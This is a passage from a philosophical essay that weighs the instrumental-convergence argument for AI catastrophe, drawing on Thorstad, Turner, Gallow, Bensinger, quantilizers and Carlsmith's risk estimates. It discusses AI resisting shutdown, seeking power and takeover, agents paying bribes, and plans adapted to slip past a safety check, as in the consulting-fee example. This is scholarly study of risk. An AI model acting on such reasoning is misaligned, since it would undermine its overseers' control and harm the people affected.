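In his 2026 paper, Thorstad challenges the step from these results to catastrophe. He first argues that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument requires AIs that seek enough power to disempower humanity, but Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Resistance to shutdown explains why people might be unable to stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why the AI would try to take over in the first place.

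Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture. An agent with high POWER is well placed to reach its goals, whatever they are, and those goals might be benign. Thorstad's example is an agent that wants to save the whales. A defender of the argument can accept all of this and still use the theorems to support P3, which requires only that certain means help with most goals, but the theorems don't support P5.

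His second objection is a variation on the shutdown case. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside it. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland.

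In the export agent's case, replacing Off with nine Dreamland states gives twelve possible outcomes. If one of them has the reward, entering Dreamland is best in nine of the twelve relabellings, so the method now favours leaving by the same three-to-one ratio that it previously gave for staying on. Thorstad says defenders have two options. They can accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, which would give developers an easy way to make them safe. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then counting states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

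Defenders should choose the second option. A container agent has no use for Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, because no containers leave port there. The argument should count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent might care about, and staying on in the real world seems to offer far more of those than being switched off does. This reply is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about which goals are likely. That judgement can't come from the theorem, which treats a preference for one sheep-counting state over another the same as a preference for one market over another.

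Another reply doesn't depend on the agent's goals, but it shows only that the agent might wait before entering Dreamland. In Thorstad's version, an agent that stays out loses its chance to enter. If Dreamland remained open, an agent that stayed out today could still reach the three markets and all of Dreamland's states, so it would have no reason to enter at once. But an agent that wanted to count sheep could still enter tomorrow.

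Thorstad's most important objection is that relabelling an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent. He describes an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it will shut itself down. Most relabellings of its values would make it stay on, but it acts on the values it has. The relabellings would matter only if slightly different training could easily have given the agent the relabelled values.

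He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't just luck that his values aren't swapped. If blackmail and murder were also options, there would be many more ways to reassign the numbers that favour crime, but he would hardly be more likely to commit a crime.

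Turner and colleagues largely agree. They say the count is a reasonable guide when we know nothing else about the goal, but that we do know more, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count still matters when designers fail. Suppose training gives the export agent a goal that favours accepting shutdown 90% of the time, and otherwise puts the reward on one of the four outcomes at random. The agent would accept shutdown in 92.5% of cases and resist in 7.5%. The theorem affects only how the failures divide between accepting and resisting shutdown. We can't use it to estimate how often training fails, or to tell whether the failures are anything like random.

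### Desires drawn at random

Gallow gives the defenders of convergence what they ask for about goals and checks what follows. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. A function D gives a number to each world W, meaning each complete way things could turn out. Every world has the same expected number, numbers above and below that average are equally likely, and the number for one world carries no information about the number for another. Sia chooses the act A with the highest expected result,

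Σ_W D(W) · P_A(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability that world W comes about if Sia does A.

Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds whether the choice is between making tea and making coffee or between making tea and seizing a power station. Sia might care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself, so it might prefer to keep calculating the digits of π rather than stop to dismantle humanity.

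With more acts to choose from, a bias appears towards those that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to produce one world has that world's value, which may be extremely high or extremely low. An act that might produce any of several worlds has an average of their values, which is usually closer to the middle, so it is less often the best act available. If the random desires follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to

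‖P_A‖ = √(Σ_W P_A(W)²)

This is 1 for an act whose result is certain, about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results and 0.5 for an act with four. In one of Gallow's examples, the bias is fairly mild, and Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks that, if anything, it counts against cognitive enhancement, because Sia can't be sure what it would choose afterwards.

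A second bias favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and could first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its current desires, it can still pick whichever it now prefers. Sia therefore compares one world, in which it changes its desires and gets a, with the better of two worlds in which it keeps them and gets either a or b. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be the one Sia values most, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

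Sia also tends to favour acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose it can take only one of five prizes, with a different one on offer each day. It takes the first prize only if it wants that one most, so it waits four times out of five. This is the same count as in the shutdown example, with prizes instead of outcomes, but Gallow gets the result without relabelling anything.

He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. To separate survival from having more choices, he imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same two options again. Sia is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. But the game is unusual because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing further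 to decide, whereas an agent that stays in operation can normally go on choosing.

Defenders have a better objection, which concerns sequences of actions. Money is useful only for what an agent does with it later. Suppose Sia could carry out any one of twelve projects, eleven of which require money, and each is equally likely to be its favourite. Gallow proves that, given any two complete plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But eleven of the twelve plans begin with getting money, so Sia will get money first about 92% of the time.

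Gallow's own bias towards more choices implies this result, so his disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than it looks. Some disagreement remains because the result depends on which projects are included. With another hundred projects that need no money, Sia would get money first only about 10% of the time. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions that a superintelligence might face, and without one nobody can calculate how often resources would be worth getting. P1 supports the defender's case here. One of Gallow's counterexamples is an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay the milk. People would give a powerful AI harder tasks than that, and more of the plans for those tasks would need money or computers.

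Gallow also answers the suggestion that a superintelligence would pursue more resources than people do because getting them would cost it less. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. This is true of costs such as boredom or guilt, but it is less convincing about time, because an AI that can earn in an hour what takes a person a year gives up much less of whatever else it wants to do.

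None of the three biases clearly leads to human extinction. People might threaten Sia's desires or its future choices, but they also create choices, since other agents force it to make decisions it wouldn't face alone. Trying to eliminate people could leave a lot to chance, because the result would depend on how they responded. A bias also doesn't make any particular act likely. Gallow points out that someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

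### Ranking options by power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney also treats convergence as a question about choices under uncertainty, and he defines power much as Turner and colleagues do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for predicting what an agent will do. This is because we can't always tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing something about its final goals.

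Suppose the export agent can gain either unlimited credit at a bank or complete control of a port. Each would let it bring about some outcomes that the other wouldn't. An agent that wants containers to depart would choose the port, and one that wants to endow hospitals would choose the credit. Both would be seeking power, but you couldn't have predicted either choice from that alone. The POWER formula could score the two options only after somebody had chosen a distribution over goals, and a different distribution could reverse their order.

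This difficulty shrinks as an option approaches absolute power. An agent in control of every bank and every port could do nearly everything that either of the smaller options would allow, so you could rank that option above the other two without knowing whether the agent wanted containers or hospitals. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is a better guide to agents with a real opportunity to gain such power. But even for them, the ranking compares what each option would give the agent if it succeeded. A bid for control of every bank and port might fail, and the agent could then lose the credit, the port and its chance to stay in operation.

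## Does the danger lie in the plans or in the AI that chooses among them?

If an agent judged plans only by their chance of success, the risk of failure would be its only reason not to try to take over every bank and port. According to P4, a powerful AI would choose plans in roughly this way. Some writers think the danger doesn't depend on how the AI chooses, because nearly every plan that achieves something hard enough is dangerous, whoever thinks of it.

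### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, makes this claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve a technological goal far beyond what people can do now. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. He claims carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone.

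Bensinger argues that succeeding at something this hard usually involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and eliminating threats. Like Bostrom, he counts people as both resources and threats, and he adds that they might build a rival AI. He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself" and not in some special feature of the agent. He thinks people find this hard to believe because nearly every impressive plan we have seen came from other people, who share most of our values.

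If he is right, limiting an AI to proposing plans for people to carry out wouldn't help much, because someone who followed a deadly plan without understanding it would do the same damage as a machine.

How likely an AI is to pick a dangerous plan depends on the probability of each plan as well as the number of dangerous ones. Suppose that 1,000 plans would double exports, and that 900 of them do serious harm along the way. If all are equally likely, the chance of harm is 90%. But one common weighting halves a plan's probability for every extra bit of length. If the 100 harmless plans are each 10 bits shorter than the harmful ones, each is 1,024 times as likely as a harmful one, and the chance of harm falls to about 0.9%. If the harmful plans are 10 bits shorter instead, it rises to about 99.99%.

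Bensinger therefore needs a reason to think that an AI's choice would resemble his random draw. He says that developers are building powerful general search processes, and that the plans these processes find will be more like a random plan than like the work of a civilisation of people like John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. In a footnote he grants that neither comparison is a good approximation. He argues that we trust plans because they are weak or because human minds produced them, and he expects neither to be true of a powerful AI's plans.

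Quintin Pope, who also objects to counting possible goals, answered that one can describe any training process as random sampling with some weighting. The description proves nothing until somebody says how an AI's weighting differs from the one that human learning produces. Other readers replied that any difference is enough, since an arbitrary departure from human thinking is unlikely to lead to plans that suit humans. Pope pointed out that people also differ from one another without being in hopeless conflict, and that training on human writing makes networks at least somewhat human-like. He seems right that a difference alone shows little. We would need to know how large it is and whether it affects the choices that matter, such as whether to bribe a customs officer.

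### Most goals and most plans

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, replied to Bensinger in January 2026 in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI decides what to do next, including its goals, its rules of thumb and how it searches for plans.

Bensinger claims that most *plans* that achieve a single hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls this success-conditioned convergence and argues that it is different from instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* give an agent reason to do similar things. Either could be true without the other. If money helped with nearly every goal but there were always plenty of honest ways to earn it, agents with different goals would converge on earning money and most of their plans would be harmless. If nearly every way of inventing brain emulation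 were deadly, that alone wouldn't show that agents with other goals had anything in common.

Turner thinks both claims require assumptions about how an AI chooses. His own theorems cover only decision-makers whose choices respond to their goals in certain ways. Bensinger's claim requires a probability for each successful plan, and weighting plans by length already assumes something about which plans an AI would think of and select. An AI that hated lying would choose a different plan from the same list than one that hated people.

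### The price of a safe plan

What the world does determine, according to Turner, is how much success an AI must give up to stay safe. Let S(p) be the probability that plan p succeeds. An AI that cares only about success chooses

p* = argmax_p S(p)

while a safe one chooses the best plan from those that do no serious harm. The alignment tax is the difference between their chances:

tax = max S(p) over all plans − max S(p) over safe plans

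For the sake of argument, Turner assumes that the line between safe and dangerous plans is in the right place.

The tax is zero if the best safe plan works as well as any other, as it would for translating the company's catalogue. Any danger then comes entirely from the way the AI chooses. The tax is highest if no safe plan can succeed. Turner's example is the task of torturing everyone forever, which is dangerous whatever the AI's psychology. He notes that Bensinger doesn't claim this about inventing brain emulation.

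Most hard and useful tasks presumably fall in between. Suppose the export agent's best plan includes bribes and has a 90% chance of doubling exports, while its best honest plan has a 70% chance. The tax is 20 percentage points. Customs officers, competitors and foreign demand determine the size of the tax, but the agent still chooses between the plans.

An agent that cares only about success will reject the honest plan even if that plan is only a tenth of a percentage point less likely to succeed. So if P4 is true in its strictest form, the size of the difference hardly matters. It matters a great deal for an agent with some scruples. An agent willing to give up at most 10 percentage points to avoid bribery will stay honest when the difference is 5 points but pay bribes when it is 20. Such an agent could behave well for years on easy tasks and then act dishonestly on a hard one without any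 change in its values.

Companies might prefer AI that doesn't incur the tax, because it succeeds more often and they can sell it for more. Turner replies that this argument is about economic competition, and that anyone making it still has to explain how competition would affect the way AIs choose.

Turner allows that a weaker conjecture might be true, that optimising an AI hard for success may, by default, produce a way of choosing that favours dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are unsafe. This is close to P4, and it makes the premise a claim about training that could turn out to be false. Developers who rewarded success might also reward honesty enough to keep the agent from paying bribes. He doesn't argue that they will manage this, or that powerful AI will be safe.

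### Gas behind a sliding door

One reader of Turner's post thought he had dismissed Bensinger's claim too quickly, and offered an analogy. An open sliding door connects two equal containers of gas, and someone closes it in the hope of trapping more than 55% of the particles on the left. With 1,000 particles, each equally likely to be on either side, the chance of success is about 0.07%. With 10,000, it is roughly 1 in 10²³. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door at the right moments could do it. But if a person without such a device fails, the rarity of such lopsided arrangements is a good explanation.

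The reader suggested that "most programs that lead to brain emulation would kill humanity" might explain a real disaster in the same way, but might not if real AIs are very unlike a random draw from those programs. We can't tell which is true just from knowing that a safe AI is possible in principle, just as the possibility of the clever device doesn't help the person at the door. Turner answered that it would still be wrong to blame the programs *instead of* the way people select them, and that how much the selection matters depends on the task and its alignment tax.

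The analogy is a fair warning to anyone reassured by Turner's argument. However, a person closing a door doesn't try to sort the particles, while AI developers work hard to shape which plans their systems prefer. Training is an attempt to build the sorting device, and the analogy can't show how well that attempt works.

Another reader complained that "psychology" was the wrong word for something so broad. Turner's definition includes the psychology of an AI that never takes an action a perfect judge would call unsafe. Someone can easily describe this psychology without having any idea how to build it.

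### The stadium builder

People can also make an AI seem more typical than it is by forgetting what they know about it. In 2025 a critic accused MIRI's essay *The Problem* of this mistake, which the critic named "diagnostic dilution". In the critic's simplified version, the essay argues that an AI doing valuable long-term work must behave as though it pursues goals, that goal-directed agents in general benefit from eliminating threats, and that such an AI would therefore probably eliminate people if it could.

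The critic compares this to guessing how many children a new acquaintance has. The answer is a whole number that fits in a standard unit of computer memory, which can hold any whole number from 0 to about 2.1 billion. More than 99.9% of those numbers are above a million. Someone who went only by that proportion would expect the acquaintance to have over a million children.

Let X be a specific description, Y a more general one that follows from it, and A the outcome we want to predict. The mistake is to use P(A | Y), the probability of A given Y, when we know X and should use P(A | X). The two can differ greatly. If 990 out of 1,000 goal-directed systems would attack people who might interfere, and an AI that builds football stadiums is always one of the other 10, then P(A | Y) is 99% and P(A | X) is zero.

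The critic chose stadiums because building one clearly requires many things that look goal-directed, such as negotiating with contractors and revising plans after a setback. If you imagine the work in detail, you can see why the builder needs these abilities, but not why it would need to eliminate anyone. The idea that it would comes only from the claim about agents in general.

Several readers defended MIRI. One objected that these numbers are possible only if stadium builders are a tiny and unusual part of the goal-directed class, but systems that carry out long projects are its standard example. The critic answered that any particular behaviour is rare among all imaginable agents. Even if most dangerous agents carry out long projects, most systems that carry out long projects might not be dangerous.

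Other readers questioned the stadium example. A real builder has to deal with squatters, dishonest contractors and hostile regulators, so it needs some ability to handle threats. People already know how to build stadiums and can check the result, but that may not be true of eliminating all diseases. If training accidentally produced an AI that wanted stadiums whether or not they were legal, it might threaten a mayor who refused a permit. An AI that ran a stadium to earn as much as possible, with no end date, might find the whole economy useful for that goal.

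The critic replied that some of these readers had read a goal into the example, which assumes only that the AI *does* build stadiums, not that it wants stadiums above everything else. Curing diseases would be harder, but most of the work would still be recognisable science, negotiation and office politics. The critic accepts that an AI under cyberattack or military attack might have to seek out and remove threats, and that very capable systems might pick up habits common to goal-directed agents as a side effect of training. *The Problem* would then have to argue that this side effect occurs, which the critic doubts.

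One reason for this doubt is that people might build the AI in a way that lets them observe most of the relevant behaviour beforehand. They could combine many systems, each doing work close to what it did in training, or train one system in a detailed simulation and watch what it does there. But a reader pointed out that a simulated world is big, and that subtle harm could escape notice even with a camera at every point.

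The critic is right that the inference is invalid, because it leaves out P4. The replies about illegal stadiums and endless profits supply P4 by assuming that nothing else in the AI restrains it. That may be a reasonable forecast for some systems, but it doesn't follow from their ability to finish long projects.

### Checking the plans first

Suppose the company blocks any plan that fails a safety check, instead of relying on the export agent to avoid harmful ones. The check rejects 99% of harmful plans and wrongly rejects 1% of harmless ones. Among the 1,000 successful plans, it passes 9 of the 900 harmful ones and 99 of the 100 harmless ones. A plan picked at random from those 108 has an 8.3% chance of being harmful.

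So even if nine in ten successful plans are harmful, an AI that chooses among them need not choose a harmful one nine times in ten. The check divides the odds of harm by 99, which lowers the chance of a harmful choice from 90% to about 8%. If the AI had to choose ten plans this way, the chance that at least one was harmful would be about 58%. The result also depends on how rare harmless plans are. If only one successful plan in 1,000 were harmless, about ten harmful plans would pass the same check for every harmless one, and a plan chosen at random from those that passed would be harmful 91% of the time.

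A second check of the same quality would reduce the 8.3% to about 0.09% if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but two checks that use similar models might well make the same mistakes.

All these figures assume that the agent picks at random from the plans that pass. Suppose instead that it picks the one most likely to succeed, and that bribes and stolen data make the nine harmful plans that passed more effective than the harmless ones. It will then pick a harmful plan every time.

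The agent might also search for plans that pass the check. If the check rejects a bribe, the agent can try paying the customs officer's brother a consulting fee. The 99% success rate no longer applies, because it came from plans that nobody had adapted to the check. If the check catches only half of the adapted plans, 450 harmful plans pass along with the 99 harmless ones, and even a plan picked at random from these has an 82% chance of being harmful.

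The agent can do this without intending to cheat. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they act on, argues that any large and rich enough set of possibilities is bound to contain some that amount to adversarial strategies. An agent can come across one of these by trial and error if it keeps revising its plan until the plan passes the check.

An agent that itself objected to corrupting officials would have no reason to use the consulting fee. It would treat a rejection as a sign that something was wrong with its plan, and could use its understanding of what the managers mean to help find the fault. The same check is therefore much more effective on an AI that has some scruples than on one that fits P4.

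### Choosing from ordinary plans

Another approach is to have the AI search less hard. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer starts with a probability distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities from γ. If q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

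This puts a limit on harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Concentrating on the best tenth of actions makes each of them at most ten times as likely as before. In general, if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiply both sides by the harm c(a) that each action does, which can be zero but not negative, and add up over all actions:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from γ

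With q at 0.1 the expected harm is at most 10 times the ordinary level, and with q at 0.01 it is at most 100 times. Suppose one in a million plans that the exporter's human staff might adopt would cause a catastrophe. Even if every catastrophic plan ranked near the top, a quantilizer that picks from the best 1% of their plans would cause a catastrophe at most once in 10,000 times, while a maximiser would cause one every time if a catastrophic plan ranked first. Taylor also proved that no other rule gets better results within the same limit on harm.

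The proposal bears on convergence because a quantilizer rarely chooses a plan that is very improbable under γ, however useful the plan would be. Seizing control of all the world's shipping is such a plan if people hardly ever try it. An agent that stops at a "good enough" result doesn't have this protection, because it could reach its threshold by building a maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer would avoid doing that if it were also very improbable under γ.

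Choosing less greedily isn't enough, because the protection comes from γ. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyses decision rules including quantilizers whose γ gives every option the same probability. If γ gave the exporter's 1,000 successful plans equal probability, a quantilizer with q set to 1 would be making Bensinger's random draw, and would pick a harmful plan 90% of the time.

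*Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy γ would come from, and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no special reason to keep the same method when it improves itself or builds another agent.

Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they face a series of decisions. If the export agent applied a q of 0.1 separately to each of 50 decisions, the limits on harm would multiply, and the whole plan could be up to 10⁵⁰ times as harmful as an ordinary one. Picking a whole plan from the best tenth would keep the limit at 10, but the agent would then have to commit to two years of decisions in advance or find a way to rank complete strategies for responding to whatever happened.

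Language models are a natural source for γ, since they learn from what people write. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking such a model how a good person would do a task, taking many answers and using one of the best. This gains little for the number of answers it requires. Picking the best of 1,000 answers narrows the choice by about 10 bits, while singling out one of the exporter's 10⁵⁰ plans takes 166. As the number of answers grows, the best ones also come from the model playing less and less ordinary characters, one of which might be a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant human. The post concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than the underlying model. A commenter replied that a quantilizer should be compared with a maximiser, and can still be safer than one when the model's ordinary answers are safe and the task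 needs only light filtering.

Even Taylor's limit is useful only if ordinary actions do little expected harm. *When to use quantilization* argues that this condition may not hold for a fully general agent, because its actions can have enormous effects that nobody foresees. Suppose ordinary plans do an average of 1,000 units of unforeseen good and 999 units of unforeseen harm. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 could do up to 9,990 units of harm on average and none of the good. If the unforeseen gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of people comes with any guarantee, and an AI limited to that could think faster than the people it imitated but no better than they do.

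## When would seeking power become a catastrophe?

An AI that chose plans purely by their chance of success could still stop far short of disempowering humanity. P5 therefore requires catastrophic pursuit, which in Thorstad's comparison with people who want money goes well beyond even robbing a bank. He thinks hardly anyone tries to control humanity partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

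An export agent that broke into a rival's servers would be like the bank robber. To show that the agent would cause a catastrophe, defenders of the argument have to explain why it would go on seeking more power.

### How badly misaligned would an AI have to be?

The usual explanation is misalignment, but Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it might not want to rule them. He describes two much stronger forms that would support P5. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI cares far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", an AI may care a lot about disempowerment, but it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the disempowerment.

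A simple calculation shows the difference. Let G be what the AI would gain, by its own standards, from taking control, and let D be how bad it considers human disempowerment. Let L be what it would lose if the attempt failed, and p its chance of success. Compared with carrying on as before, the attempt is worthwhile if

p(G − D) > (1 − p)L

Suppose G is 1,000 and L is 300 for the container agent. If D is 100, the agent has a reason to try once its chance of success is above 25%. If D is 1,000 or more, it has no reason to try, whatever its chance of success. Underweighting means D is too low, and swamping means G is large enough to exceed even a reasonable D. A small error in D often makes no difference. If D should be 2,000 and the agent puts it at 1,900, the agent still never tries.

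Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals and that developers may fail to notice them. In one of his examples, an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful cut them down as fast as it could, which led to deforestation in new surroundings. But he argues that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that P5 requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He expects such mistakes to become rarer and less extreme as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of situations, much as they do in people.

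Defenders answer that a small error can cause a catastrophe if the AI always wants more of something. Suppose the AI that likes green tea counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000,000 and each extra cup of tea as a gain of only 0.001. If it ruled the world, it could make eight billion people drink one more cup a day, gaining 8,000,000 on the first day alone. If it instead valued all the extra tea in the world at no more than 1,000 in total, it would have no reason to take over.

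Open-ended goals also bring agents into conflict even when those goals seem compatible. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be happy with a world of red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they become rivals for it.

This is a good answer to Thorstad's point about mild misalignment, but only for goals with no limit. Much then depends on whether people can give AI limited goals.

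### Quotas and deadlines

Suppose the export agent gets full marks if exports double and nothing extra if they triple. Seizing the port can help only by making it more likely that exports double. If an honest plan has a 99% chance of success, seizing the port can add at most one percentage point, but if the honest plan has a 70% chance, it could add up to 30. A quota like this therefore offers the most protection on easy tasks, but according to P1, people will also give AI hard ones.

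A deadline also limits the gain, because anything the agent acquires after the two years is useless to it. A takeover would therefore have to be quick to be worth attempting.

A quota can fail because some doubt always remains about whether it has been met, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Arbital has a more extreme case, an AI whose only goal is to keep a button pressed for as long as possible. It would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them, and it could always make its plan slightly safer by using up another star. Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, quotes both cases and objects that an AI would behave like this only under extreme pressure to optimise. Crawford argues that nobody has an economic reason to apply such pressure, because a fortress around a button is a terrible investment and companies will want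 AI that understands return on investment.

Even a small downside to each check can make the export agent stop checking, but only if the agent itself takes that downside into account. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted, and each check halves that chance. Suppose also that the agent considers each check as bad as a drop of 0.01 percentage points in its chance of success. The sixth check raises its chance of success by about 0.016 points and the seventh would raise it by about 0.008, so the agent stops after six.

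An AI that cares about returns would avoid wasting resources, but it might still take over if the return were good enough. Crawford says that a realistic paperclip factory would seek profit and so would not flood the market. However, profit has no upper limit, and seizing a port could give an excellent return if it took few enough resources. A small change in wording can also make a limited goal open-ended. If an agent's goal is to keep exports doubled, rather than just to double them, it can never finish.

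Crawford dismisses the worry that an agent with a modest goal might build a maximiser as speculation piled on speculation, but this seems more likely to happen with agents that regularly delegate parts of their work to other agents. A limited instruction also does little good if training has given the AI an unlimited goal, as it did with the container agent.

### Putting numbers on the argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of each step towards a catastrophe by 2070. He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans to reach objectives, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier premises are true.

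| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
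| 5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's fifth premise is the closest to P5. He sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the disempowerment of everyone. He expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, and companies and governments to have strong reasons to prevent larger ones. But if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably ignored several warnings, and he thinks the outlook is dire.

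In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original 5% allowed for the chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. If you assume that someone will be able to and keep his other numbers, the estimate rises to about 8%. This is a better figure to compare with an argument about what powerful AI would do, and it is still far below 50%. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

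Some critics distrust the whole method of multiplying probabilities. Yudkowsky calls the mistake they see in it the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith accepts that multiplying can mislead. One danger is that people estimate the chance of each premise without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose an argument has three premises, and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first premise is true, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If both are true, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct product is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

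People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps lowers the probability they give its conclusion. Someone who never goes above 90% for a premise can reach at most 73% with three premises and 48% with seven. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the premises were false, for example if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this.

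In Carlsmith's defence, using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

Thorstad cites a related argument that the philosopher Leonard Dung published in 2024. It has five premises about what will happen by 2100: people will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity, somebody will build it, some of it will be misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and it will succeed. The last premise is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if its attempt would succeed. Carlsmith asks separately whether people could still stop an AI that had begun to seize power, whereas Dung has to answer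 that question in his first premise. Dung leaves readers to supply their own probabilities.

Dung counts an AI as misaligned if its goals are not the ones its designers wanted. This makes it easy to believe that somebody will build a misaligned AI, but the definition includes the AI that likes green tea too much. That makes it much harder to defend his next premise, that a misaligned AI would try to take over once it was confident of winning. He argues that it would have a lot to gain and little to lose. If the AI is confident of winning, p in the formula above is close to 1 and the risk of failure hardly matters, but the AI still has a reason to try only if G is greater than D. Dung concedes that an AI with a messy mixture of motives, like a person's, might hold back, but he doubts that this would make its goals friendly to people.

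### Would a conflict of goals destroy humanity?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from a simpler argument, that AI will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean cause extinction, reduce the population drastically for thousands of years, or leave people unable to control their own future. They consider four ways humanity might survive. In one, powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity. They doubt that people can rely on this, partly because they expect developers to build AI that promotes some people's welfare over others', which will bring it into conflict with humans.

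Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict doesn't entail destruction. Nation states also pursue long-term goals that benefit some people and not others, and they often come into conflict. Showing that they will destroy humanity would require explaining how, for example by discussing nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them. Svarc makes a similar objection to the appeal to instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always pursue more. According to Svarc, Cappelen and his co-authors need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is an AI's best option *even if* this destroys humanity.

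Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to both points, and answer that they never claimed to prove that alignment would fail. They also see two differences between AI and nation states. First, states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires each side to be able to hurt the other, and people may be unable to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. Second, Cappelen and colleagues are considering thousands of years, and wars between states could also cause extinction in that time.

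Their point about deterrence is strong. People deter an AI by making L large and p small, and a sufficiently powerful AI could avoid both. But a large country may also leave a weak neighbour alone because conquest would appall its own citizens. An AI might have a similar reason for restraint if it valued people's freedom enough, so deterrence matters most for an AI that Thorstad would already count as catastrophically misaligned.

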